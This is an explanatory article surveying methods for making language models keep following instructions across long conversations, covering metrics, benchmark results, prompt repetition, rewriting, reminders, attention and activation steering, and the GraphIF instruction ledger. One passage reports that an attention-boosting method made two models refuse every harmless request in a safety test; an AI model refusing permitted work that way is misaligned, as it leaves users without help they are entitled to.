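# Training-free and fine-tuning methods for making language models follow instructions: cost, generalisation and evidence

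## What following instructions across a conversation means and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, follow instructions when their replies meet the requirements a user states, such as a length, a format, a tone or a word to avoid. A user may state all the requirements in one message. Over a longer conversation, the user adds, changes and cancels requirements, and every reply has to meet the ones that still apply. Models do this less reliably than they carry out one complete request. Remedies either change the prompt or the software around the model, or train the model further.

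Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft an advertisement for a flat to let and to end every reply with "Shall I go on?". In the second message, the user asks for all replies to stay under sixty words. In the third, the user withdraws the closing phrase. In the fourth, the user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. The answer should be under sixty words, because the user never lifted that limit, and it should not end with "Shall I go on?".

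The word limit and the closing phrase are constraints, each a single requirement that someone can check. Instruction adherence is how fully the replies satisfy the instructions in force at that point in the conversation. It can fail in two ways, and *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) defines a measure for each that a program can compute. At each turn, the method keeps one list of the constraints in force and another of those the user has withdrawn or replaced. Persistence is the share of the first list that the reply satisfies, and relapse is the share of the second that it still acts on. A ninety-word kettle answer ending in "Shall I go on?" scores 0 on persistence and 1 on relapse. A fifty-word answer with the same ending scores 1 on both. A model that obeyed every constraint it had ever been given would also score 1 on both, so neither score is very informative alone.

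The relapse measure must also exclude replies that satisfy a lifted constraint by chance. If a user bans the word "very" and later lifts the ban, most replies will lack the word anyway. When Varshney and Yadav gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, tasks with no constraints, about 95% of its replies lacked the word. They therefore count relapse only for types of constraint that such replies satisfy at most 10% of the time. In ordinary chat, the same model's persistence fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth, and its relapse averaged 0.11 on the turns after a change.

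### What the model receives, and what a remedy can change

A language model does not retain the conversation between turns. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model normally joins the conversation so far and the new message into one text, which the model then continues. By the time of the kettle question, that text contains both the request for a closing phrase and its withdrawal, and the model has to infer from the wording that the later message cancels the earlier one.

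The text also includes the model's own earlier replies, which affect whether it keeps following an instruction. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, built conversations of up to 50 turns out of prewritten filler, then tested whether four Gemma and Llama 3 models (7 to 70 billion parameters) still obeyed an instruction. Compliance was far higher when the filler replies had obeyed the instruction than when they had broken it, so one lapse can make another more likely.

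How a model processes text depends on its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Researchers run most controlled comparisons of remedies on open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which a university group can afford to retrain.

A training-free method changes the prompt, changes how the software generates the reply, or adds programs that track instructions and check drafts, all without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on example conversations, and changes its weights or those of a small add-on.

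Some methods are close to the line between training-free methods and fine-tuning. Automatic prompt optimisation searches for the prompt wording that scores best on a set of labelled examples. It needs data, as training does, but it is training-free because it produces text and changes no weights. Prompt tuning and prefix tuning also leave the original weights unchanged, but they add a set of numbers alongside the user's text. They find these numbers the way a model is trained, through many small corrections that each reduce the error on the examples. Both methods therefore count as fine-tuning, as does LoRA, which trains small matrices that the software adds to the model's existing ones.

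Some papers divide the field differently. Robinette and colleagues list prompt tuning and prefix tuning under prompting. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn research, groups worked examples in the prompt with fine-tuning as "model-centric" methods and puts external memory in a separate group. A claim that "prompting" beats "training", or the reverse, may therefore cover different methods in different papers.

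### Counting satisfied constraints

Most experiments report one or both of two scores. Suppose a test collects m replies, and nᵢ constraints are in force for reply i. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if reply i satisfies constraint j and 0 if it does not. The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) and the instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) are then:

CSR = (1/m) Σᵢ [ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ ]

ISR = (1/m) Σᵢ [ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ ]

CSR averages the share of constraints that each reply meets. ISR multiplies a reply's constraint scores (1 if met, 0 if not), so a reply scores only if it meets every constraint. If three replies have four constraints each and meet 4, 3 and 3 of them, CSR is (100 + 75 + 75) / 3, or 83%, and ISR is one reply in three, or 33%.

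Real results show gaps of the same size. Li, Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of conversations of more than 20 turns in *GraphIF*, a paper on a training-free method. Before any remedy was applied, the model's CSR was 80% and its ISR 51% on one set, and 71% and 23% on the other. ISR is the more relevant measure for a user who needs the whole instruction carried out.

ISR also magnifies changes in how often a model meets each constraint. If four constraints are independent and the model meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If it meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all four about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A gain of five points per constraint thus raises ISR by more than fifteen points, even if the model is no better at handling constraints together. A method can therefore look much stronger when a paper reports only ISR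 than when it reports only CSR.

Treating constraints as independent is a simplification. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on the all-or-nothing measure and found an average pass rate of 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The pass rate fell even though the share of individual constraints satisfied stayed between 33% and 40%. If models met each constraint independently 40% of the time, they would pass 16% of the time with two constraints and 6% with three. The measured rates are higher, in part because the average mixes strong models with weak ones.

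### Who decides whether a reply complies

A short program can check some constraints. It can count words, look for a phrase at the end, or test whether the output is valid JSON (a structured data format), and it gives the same result every time. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, uses this kind of check. It has 541 single-turn prompts that draw on 25 types of constraint, and leading models now score close to the maximum.

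Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns and eight languages. It has 4,501 conversations, 909 of them in English. Robinette and colleagues say each new turn replaces the previous instruction, but Varshney and Yadav, who ran the test, say the constraints accumulate and never lapse. In their run, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied everything asked of it in 73.5% of conversations at the first turn, 55.7% at the second and 40.0% at the third.

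A model with perfect recall would show nearly the same decline if each turn added requirements as hard as the first turn's, because its chance of meeting all of them would fall from 0.735 to 0.54 after two turns and 0.40 after three. A falling all-or-nothing score therefore can't show whether a model is losing track of earlier instructions or just has more of them to meet. Scoring each constraint separately helps to distinguish the two, but results depend on how the test is set up. Xu and colleagues saw no trend between four and ten turns, and models met constraints from the opening message as often as recent ones. In their test, though, a strong model had written all the earlier replies in advance, and the user never withdrew anything. Varshney and Yadav let the small Llama model build on its own replies while the user kept changing the rules, and persistence dropped by about a quarter.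 Length may matter more in longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 conversations with 50 turns each, found that accuracy declined as conversations grew, even when the user set all the constraints at the start and never changed them.

Tests have mostly neglected the withdrawal of instructions. According to *When Instructions Change* (2026), in almost all earlier multi-turn evaluations the set of constraints only grows, or annotators fix the conflicts in advance. A good score on such a test doesn't show whether a model can handle the closing phrase in the kettle conversation.

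Programs cannot check whether a reply keeps a friendly tone or suits a ten-year-old, so researchers use a second language model as a judge. The survey by Li, Shen and colleagues reports that strong model judges agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench, an early test with two-turn dialogues. Xu and colleagues measured how often judges agree with one another by giving identical replies to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Any two judges reached the same verdict on 94 to 96% of items. However, about 90% of the items pass under any judge, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7 points on average but barely changed the ranking of the models.

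A five-point difference between remedies may be real if the same judge scored both, but it is weak evidence if the scores come from two papers with different judges. GraphIF uses GPT-4o as its judge, with human verification. StateWise scores responses with programs, which are exact but can check only format.

### The same task in one message or in pieces

All these tests count constraints. The best-known study of long conversations, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), graded the finished product instead. It took 600 instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks and gave models the same information either in one message (full delivery) or over several (sharded delivery).

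One of their maths problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the opponent, the building rate, the target of 60 and the melting rate, with at most one fact per turn. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which fact to reveal next so that the conversation would run naturally. The model under test was not told that information would come in pieces. The software extracted and graded each answer the model gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the facts ran out.

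The team tested 15 models on six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. They ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, for more than 200,000 conversations. Every model's average across the tasks fell under sharded delivery. The introduction reports a drop from 90% to 65%. Averaged over all models and tasks, the detailed scores are lower but fall by a similar amount, from about 66 out of 100 with full delivery to 40 with sharded delivery, which fits the paper's headline relative loss of 39%. Captions and summaries pull both averages down because they score low even with full delivery.

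Sharding rewords the instruction as well as splitting it, so the rewording might have caused the loss. To check, the team put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Models then kept 95% of the score they got with the original instruction, which points to spreading the pieces over several turns as the main cause.

With ten runs per instruction, the team could measure aptitude and unreliability separately. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, roughly its performance on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When instructions were sharded instead of delivered in full, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 83 to 71 on good runs and from 70 to 20 on bad ones. Over all 15 models, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. Most of the decline therefore comes from inconsistency,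 as a model that can do a task delivered in pieces often fails to. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still showed a spread of 30 points or more with the deliberate randomness removed from text generation.

Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to habits visible in the transcripts. Models give a full answer before they have the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on their own wrong answer when the missing facts arrive. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this explanation and attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, with the models' underlying capability intact. The two explanations suggest different fixes, but the measured drop is the same under both.

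Each simulated conversation states its goal in the first message and eventually supplies everything needed, which real users may not do. The tasks are analytical and in English. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) call the work a controlled stress test and think it probably understates the problem in real use. They add that the grading favours sharded delivery, because a model gets several attempts and credit for the best.

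Newer models have superseded all 15. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same six kinds of task with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still lost points, from 14 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B. These losses are smaller than the roughly 27 points in the original scores, but some of the apparent progress comes from the change of method, because the repeat used no deliberate randomness and graded only the last reply. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, lost about 28 points in the original and 19 in the repeat.

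### Two positions on the remedy

In the GraphIF paper, Li and colleagues accept that further training could reduce failures across turns, but argue that it takes a lot of computation and generalises weakly because the data are limited. They conclude that a remedy should leave the model's weights unchanged. Their method uses software to map how the turns relate and gives the map to the model as text. They cite the *Beyond Single-Turn* survey for the claim about training, and report no training run of their own that would measure the computation required or how far the gains generalise.

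Laban and colleagues considered the argument that a model need only handle complete requests if outside software gathers the pieces. They tried two ways of repeating the user's earlier messages to the model. Both raised scores, but not to the level reached when the whole request was given at once, and the researchers concluded that "LLMs should natively support multi-turn interaction". The evidence for this is narrow, because they tested repetition on only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and repetition is about the simplest form of outside help. It also does not show that fine-tuning can supply the missing ability.

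Both positions could be right. Training may be expensive and narrow, while software outside the model may still recover too little adherence. A developer would then have to choose between partial remedies or combine them. Neither paper reports the experiments needed to settle the question. These would measure how much training costs for the adherence it adds, whether that gain holds for instructions absent from the training data, and how much adherence a frozen model can recover with a better method than repetition.

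## Changing what a frozen model reads or attends to

The lightest training-free methods edit the text a model receives or adjust how the model weighs it. The simplest is to repeat earlier messages, and Laban and colleagues tested two versions of this. Recap adds a final message to an ordinary sharded conversation, listing all the pieces and asking for another attempt. Snowball repeats all the earlier pieces in every message and adds the next one. Both were tested on four of the study's six kinds of task, excluding captions and summaries.

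| Average score out of 100 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full delivery | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one bulleted message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded delivery | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Sharded delivery lowers GPT-4o-mini's score by 36 points and GPT-4o's by 34. Snowball recovers 31% of that loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, while Recap recovers 44% and 52%. In the text of the original 2025 paper, Laban and colleagues say Snowball recovers 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o. The 2026 conference version keeps the same range and scores.

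Recap scores higher, but a live assistant could not use it, because its software cannot predict which message will be the user's last. The extra message also reveals that the model's earlier answers were wrong, which is information real software would not usually have. It also gives the model another attempt, which cannot lower the score because only the best attempt counts.

Even with these advantages, GPT-4o scores 14 points lower with Recap than when it gets the same list in a fresh conversation. The likely cause is the text above the list, which includes the model's own wrong answers. Laban and colleagues found that answers grew longer with each attempt as models built on earlier ones. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer after sharded than after full delivery. Recap repeats the user's words but leaves the old answers in place. A later section covers deleting the model's earlier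 replies.

Telling GPT-4o in the prompt that the user might not supply everything at once, and that it could ask for clarification, helped even less than repetition. Its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score on Python functions rose by about 7 points, but its score on tool calls fell by 6.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, also left a large gap between good and bad runs with sharded delivery. With full delivery, moving from the default of 1 to 0 cut the gap from 16.0 to 6.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 17.8 to 2.8 for GPT-4o. With sharded delivery, the gap went from 49.8 to 51.0 for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.0 to 31.8 for GPT-4o. In practice, models are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0, and a one-word difference in an early reply changes what the model reads at every later turn.

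### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* describes software that does this at every turn.

The software first needs a set of rules for rewriting. For each kind of task, the researchers took five examples that a model had failed under sharded delivery but solved under full delivery, and removed them from the test. A language model called the Refiner compares each failed conversation with the successful single prompt and writes a short list of rules for turning the first into the second. One rule is to collect numbers and other details only from the user's messages and ignore the model's replies. Another is to give the starting conditions first,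 then the events in order, and the question last.

During a conversation, another language model, the Mediator, reads these rules and the whole exchange so far. It writes one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant answers that request instead of the original conversation. In the problem about Jay's snowballs, the final request might be: "Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60?"

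The researchers tested the method on the same four kinds of task, with five runs per example. They also put the pieces in a logical order, so the scores are not exactly comparable with Snowball's.

| Model | Full delivery | Sharded delivery | Sharded, with rewriting | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
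| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

The paper reports an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full delivery, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. Tool calls improved most, by 40 to 46 points. Database queries scored 65 to 67 after rewriting, compared with 92 to 96 with full delivery. Results also varied less between runs.

Rewriting recovered about twice as much of GPT-4o-mini's loss as Snowball did, probably because the assistant's old answers were no longer in its input. Condensing the conversation is not enough by itself. An ordinary summary raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 53.6 to only 54.7, and Mem0, a program that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5.

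The researchers explain the results by splitting the assistant's work into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. The first factor is how well the model carries out a known intent, and the second is how well it infers the intent from the conversation. The paper argues that sharded delivery harms only the second factor, and that larger models or better training alone cannot fix this because users leave out information the model needs.

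The gains from rewriting support the first half of that argument more than the second. By the last turn of these tests, the user has stated every requirement. The Mediator is also a language model, and it works from the same conversation plus a few general rules. If it can recover the user's intent, further training might teach the assistant to do so too. The argument about missing information applies better to real users, who may leave a requirement unstated. Rules drawn from a person's past conversations might help there, but the benchmark cannot test this because its simulated users all behave in much the same way.

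Rewriting can also introduce mistakes that the assistant cannot notice, because it never sees the original messages. For example, the Mediator might drop a word limit or keep a closing phrase that the user has withdrawn. The benchmark does not measure this risk, and the users in its tests never withdraw anything.

Other work condenses conversations mainly for efficiency. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to fit more of a long chat into a limited input while reducing delay and cost.

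### Periodic reminders

A reminder is a message added at intervals, with the rest of the conversation left unchanged. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. In each conversation, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54. A persona is harder to check than a word limit, but it is also an instruction that should hold throughout a conversation.

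Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student ended up showing few symptoms. The researchers tested three kinds of message, each inserted before one reply and then removed. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the decline by 22–27%, and a full copy of the persona slowed it by 35–38%. For the third, another model compared the current symptoms with those at the start and wrote a correction. This slowed the decline by 87%, though the score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

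The effect of each message was brief. When the software restated the full persona on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals with a restatement and fell by an average of 5.2 over intervals without one. Part of that difference comes from the steep drop at the start of every conversation, before any restatement. Using five restatements instead of three only slightly changed the overall decline.

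Sending a message only after the persona's drift had built up enough to be visible worked no better than sending messages on a fixed schedule. It also usually required more messages than the fixed schedule's three.

The result for targeted corrections is less certain than its size suggests, because Leins and colleagues used the same judges' ratings to tell the correcting model which symptoms to adjust and to measure its success. They call this comparison exploratory, but it suggests that naming what has gone wrong helps more than repeating the original instruction.

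Reminders also reduced drift in *Drift No More?* (2025), where GPT-4.1 and two Llama 3.1 models played the user in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Drift levelled off in those conversations, whereas the student persona without reminders kept fading until the end. Leins and colleagues suggest that the agent's questions in a service conversation may keep bringing up the user's goal.

### Shifting attention towards the instructions

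Repetition, rewriting and reminders change only the text the model reads, so developers can use them through an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a company's model. The remaining methods change calculations inside the model as it runs. Any developer can apply them to a model with downloadable weights, but only the company that runs a closed model can apply them to it.

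A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each new token, components called attention heads give every earlier token a weight, and each head's weights add up to 1. The greater a token's weight, the more it contributes to the result. A developer gives a chatbot standing instructions in a text called the system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether chatbots drift from these instructions because the weights shift away from the system prompt.

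The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. At each round they replaced the latest message with a test question, and a program checked the reply. Within the eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted markedly from its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, one head's attention to the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

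Li and colleagues responded with split-softmax, which restores some of the lost weight. Let αᵢ be the weight of token i, and π the total weight of the system prompt. At every attention head, the software replaces αᵢ with αᵢ′:

αᵢ′ = (πᵏ / π) αᵢ, if token i is in the system prompt

αᵢ′ = [(1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)] αᵢ, if it is not

The developer sets k between 0 and 1, and a lower value has a stronger effect. If the system prompt has 4% of the attention weight and k is 0.5, its share rises to 20%, and each token outside the system prompt loses a sixth of its weight.

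The team compared split-softmax with two other methods. One repeated the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

log p̂(w) = log p(w | c) + α [log p(w | s, c) − log p(w | c)]

Here w is a possible next token, c is the conversation, s is the system prompt and p̂ is the adjusted probability. Setting α above 1 strengthens the system prompt's effect. This method needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, but it does not change the model's internal calculations.

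Split-softmax, repetition and guidance all made LLaMA2-70B-chat follow its system prompt more closely but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax matched or beat the other two on average. It did best early in the conversation, while repetition did better in later rounds. Guidance worked very well in the first round but became less effective afterwards. The comparison used only five system prompts and one model, which is now long out of date.

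Attention drops as the drift occurs, but the study does not show that this drop causes all of the drift. Laban and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 to 49 points when a task came in two messages instead of one. Attention to the first message has little time to fade over two messages, so restoring it would probably fix only part of the problem.

A fixed increase in attention can also be too strong when the model is already attending to the instruction. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduced SpotLight, which increases attention to marked passages only when their share falls below a target. If their current share is ψ and the target is ψ*, the software adds log(ψ*/ψ) to the marked tokens' scores, from which the model calculates their attention weights. This multiplies those weights by ψ*/ψ before the model rescales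 all the weights to add up to 1. With a target of 10%, a passage that starts with 2% of the attention has about 9.3% after rescaling.

The researchers tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In five-turn conversations with five instructions, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% across the turns without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it. For Granite 3.1 8B, the fall shrank from 22.1% to 6.3%. SpotLight also improved adherence on single prompts from IFEval, where Llama 3.1 8B satisfied every constraint in 51% of prompts, up from 42%.

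Venkateswaran and Contractor report that SpotLight did not harm the models' other abilities, and that accuracy rose on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. But for HotpotQA they marked the passages containing the facts needed for the answer. The gain therefore shows that highlighting the right evidence helps, but it is weak evidence about whether a stronger focus on instructions would harm reasoning. When they set the target far too high, Qwen2.5 7B's output became incoherent.

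In a test where models had to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, PASTA, an older method that increases attention by a fixed amount, made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request. SpotLight slightly improved the average on harmless requests, though Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) notes that SpotLight makes the model compute part of its attention twice, which slows replies. The paper's method, DIRECTER, changes the stored results of processing the earlier text. To avoid making the reply worse, it adjusts the strength of this change at each step according to how plausible the next token is.

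SpotLight also relies on the user or the surrounding software to mark the right text. In the conversation about the kettle, highlighting every instruction would draw the model's attention to both the instruction about the closing phrase and the one withdrawing it. To mark only the instructions that still apply, the software must first identify them.

### Adding an instruction to the model's activations

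Activation steering changes the numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next, known as activations. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used it to apply an instruction even when the prompt did not contain one. They gave a model pairs of requests that were identical except that one included an instruction, such as to answer in JSON. At one layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of each request, xᵢ⁺ with the instruction and xᵢ without it. Averaging the differences over N pairs gives a direction that represents the instruction:

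v = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

u = v / ‖v‖

The second line scales the direction to length 1. When the model handles a new request, the software adds a multiple of u to the activations x at that layer, at every token:

x′ = x + cu

For format instructions, the researchers set c = z̄ − xᵀu, where z̄ is the average of xᵢ⁺ᵀu. This moves the model's activations as far along u as they lie, on average, when the prompt contains the instruction. If they are already there, c is zero and the activations don't change.

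The tests used single requests and covered Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B. With no written instruction, the models met the required format about 10% of the time by chance, and steering raised this to about 30%. With a written instruction, they complied 60–90% of the time without steering, and adding it clearly helped only two of the four models. Steering works better as an addition to a written instruction than as a replacement for one.

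Steering works better for some constraints than others. A vector for brevity made replies keep to limits of one to five sentences more often. Banning a word was harder, because the vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely. Subtracting a vector for including the word had the intended effect. Steering towards a particular closing sentence did not work reliably, probably because the vector averaged over examples with different sentences. Steering would therefore be a poor way to make a model end its replies with "Shall I go on?".

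Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o score how well the replies answered the underlying request. Steering usually lowered the score slightly, about as much as adding a written instruction did. In a few cases, the steered model repeated itself or produced nonsense.

The effect of steering may fade over a long conversation, even though the software adds the vector at every token. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to put its answers in quotation marks while finding facts in long texts. Existing methods worked within about 2,000 tokens, but by 16,000 tokens compliance under one of them had dropped by more than half. The paper's own method, SKOP, which limits how much steering disturbs the model's attention, did worse than the others up to 2,000 tokens and better from 4,000 onwards. The test used long documents rather than conversations.

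*DIAL* (2026) tests steering over ten-turn conversations, but its steering component is not training-free. By the tenth turn, an instruction given only at the start had almost no effect. The model scored at most 0.20 for expressing the requested concept, compared with 0.16 without any instruction. DIAL, which steers every token, scored 0.69, down from 1.13 at the second turn.

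## Keeping an outside record of the instructions in force

Software can keep a ledger of the user's constraints outside the model and update it whenever the user adds, changes or withdraws one. By the time of the kettle question, the ledger would list the sixty-word limit as in force and the closing phrase as withdrawn. The software could build the prompt from the ledger, or check a draft against it before the user sees the reply. The model would no longer have to work out from the whole conversation which instructions still apply.

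A ledger helps only if it is correct, and the language model that usually fills it in can misread the user. The GraphIF system builds its record from freely worded conversation, but the users in its main tests never withdraw a standing instruction. ReBIND, which deals mainly with withdrawals, is tested on scripted messages with fixed wording.

### How GraphIF builds and uses its record

In GraphIF, Li and colleagues treat each turn (a user message and its reply) as a point in a graph. When a new message arrives, the software links it to the earlier turns that affect the answer and gives each link one of five labels.

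| Relation | Meaning | Example of a message |
|---|---|---|
| Global constraint | An earlier message set a rule for all later replies | "From now on, don't use any commas in your answers" |
| Context-anchored | The new message depends on the content of an earlier turn | "Who is the second person on that list?" |
| Modify | The new message asks for a change to earlier content | "Rewrite it in the style of a formal scientific report" |
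| Summary | The new message asks for a summary of earlier turns | "Sum up what we have covered" |
| New topic | The new message starts a subject or returns to an old one | "Let's go back to the first story" |

Suppose the user's first message asks for every reply to end with a particular sentence, and the eleventh asks the model to shorten its tenth reply. The software has already stored the first request in a list of global constraints, so it links the eleventh message to the first.

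To find the other links, it prompts a language model with the conversation, the new message and a notebook of the links found so far. The model names one relation at a time, and here it should choose "modify". The software then uses a second prompt, written for that relation, to find which turn the user wants to change. The model should answer 10 here, and would answer −1 if no turn fit. The software enters the answer in the notebook, adds the link to the graph and repeats the first prompt with the updated notebook. The model can then name another relation or report that it has finished.

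Next, the software turns the graph into text. For each link, it writes the relation's definition, what the link requires of this reply, and the content of the earlier turn. In the example, the requirements are a shorter version of reply 10 and the closing sentence from turn 1.

The model also drafts a reply from the conversation as usual. It then receives a final prompt containing the draft, the new message and the text from the graph, with instructions to revise the draft to meet any constraints it misses without changing its meaning. For example, if the draft is shorter but lacks the closing sentence, the model should add that sentence. The whole process takes about five model calls per reply.

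The same steps can correct mistakes about content. In one test conversation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct listed some entities from a story, and the user then asked for them in order of appearance. The model's draft got the order wrong. GraphIF linked the request to the turns containing the story and the list, and the rewritten reply was correct.

When a new global constraint conflicts with one already on the list, the new one replaces it. For example, if the user first wants every reply to begin with the letter A and later wants the letter T, only the later constraint stays on the list. The paper describes no separate step for a user who cancels a rule without replacing it, as in the kettle conversation. The model might treat the cancellation as an update, but the two main datasets do not test this.

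### What GraphIF achieved

Existing test dialogues mostly had fewer than eight turns, so Li and colleagues built two longer sets. For MT-Eval*, they merged short dialogues about the same document from an earlier benchmark, *MT-Eval* (2024), into 10 dialogues of 23 turns. For StructFlowBench*, GPT-4o wrote 32 dialogues of 24 turns, using prompts from the StructFlowBench benchmark and a plan of how the turns should relate. The researchers checked and corrected both sets by hand.

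GPT-4o's verdicts as judge agreed with human ones with a kappa of 0.92 on 138 turns from MT-Eval* and 0.72 on 240 turns from StructFlowBench*. The table shows the all-or-nothing score, ISR, in percent for five backbone models. The last three are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers have trained further.

| Backbone | MT-Eval*, model alone | MT-Eval*, GraphIF | StructFlowBench*, model alone | StructFlowBench*, GraphIF |
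|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.3 | 77.0 | 23.0 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.5 | 80.4 | 29.3 | 70.3 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 70.4 | 23.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Storm-8B | 57.0 | 81.3 | 34.1 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B | 44.4 | 77.0 | 47.9 | 69.7 |

The gains run from 22 to 53 points. CSR rose less: for Qwen2.5-7B, by 11 points on MT-Eval* and 19 on StructFlowBench*.

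Li and colleagues compared GraphIF with two memory systems. MemoryBank summarises the conversation and retrieves the passages most similar to the new message. MemoChat files the conversation by topic and has the model pick the relevant entries. On MT-Eval*, MemoryBank lowered ISR for four of the five backbones, and MemoChat lowered it by 12 to 44 points for all five. Both did better on StructFlowBench*, where MemoryBank raised ISR by about 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

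MemoChat was at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the model to use its notes, as MemoChat's designers do. Li and colleagues also changed MemoryBank to extract the constraints that the next reply must meet, which made it a rough ledger. MemoryBank's poor scores suggest that extracting constraints in a summary is not enough for models of this size.

Rewriting the draft does not explain GraphIF's gains either. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own draft, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ISR on MT-Eval* from 51.3 to 26.5. It raised ISR on StructFlowBench* from 23.0 to 30.0, but GraphIF reached 69.3.

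The researchers also removed parts of GraphIF one at a time. One version asked the model for all the relations in a single pass. Another kept the relevant earlier turns in the final prompt but left out the explanation of how they related to the new message.

| ISR | Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Eval* | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Eval* | Qwen2.5-7B, StructFlowBench* | Llama-3.1-8B, StructFlowBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
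| Model alone | 51.3 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 29.3 |
| Relations in a single pass | 21.7 | 40.9 | 27.7 | 55.1 |
| No explanation of relations | 63.5 | 63.3 | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| Full GraphIF | 77.0 | 80.4 | 69.3 | 70.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B did much worse on MT-Eval* with single-pass extraction than with no record. This is probably because the rewriting step enforces whatever the graph contains, so a wrong link can spoil a good draft. Llama-3.1-8B, however, gained from even the single-pass record, by 13 points on one set and 26 on the other.

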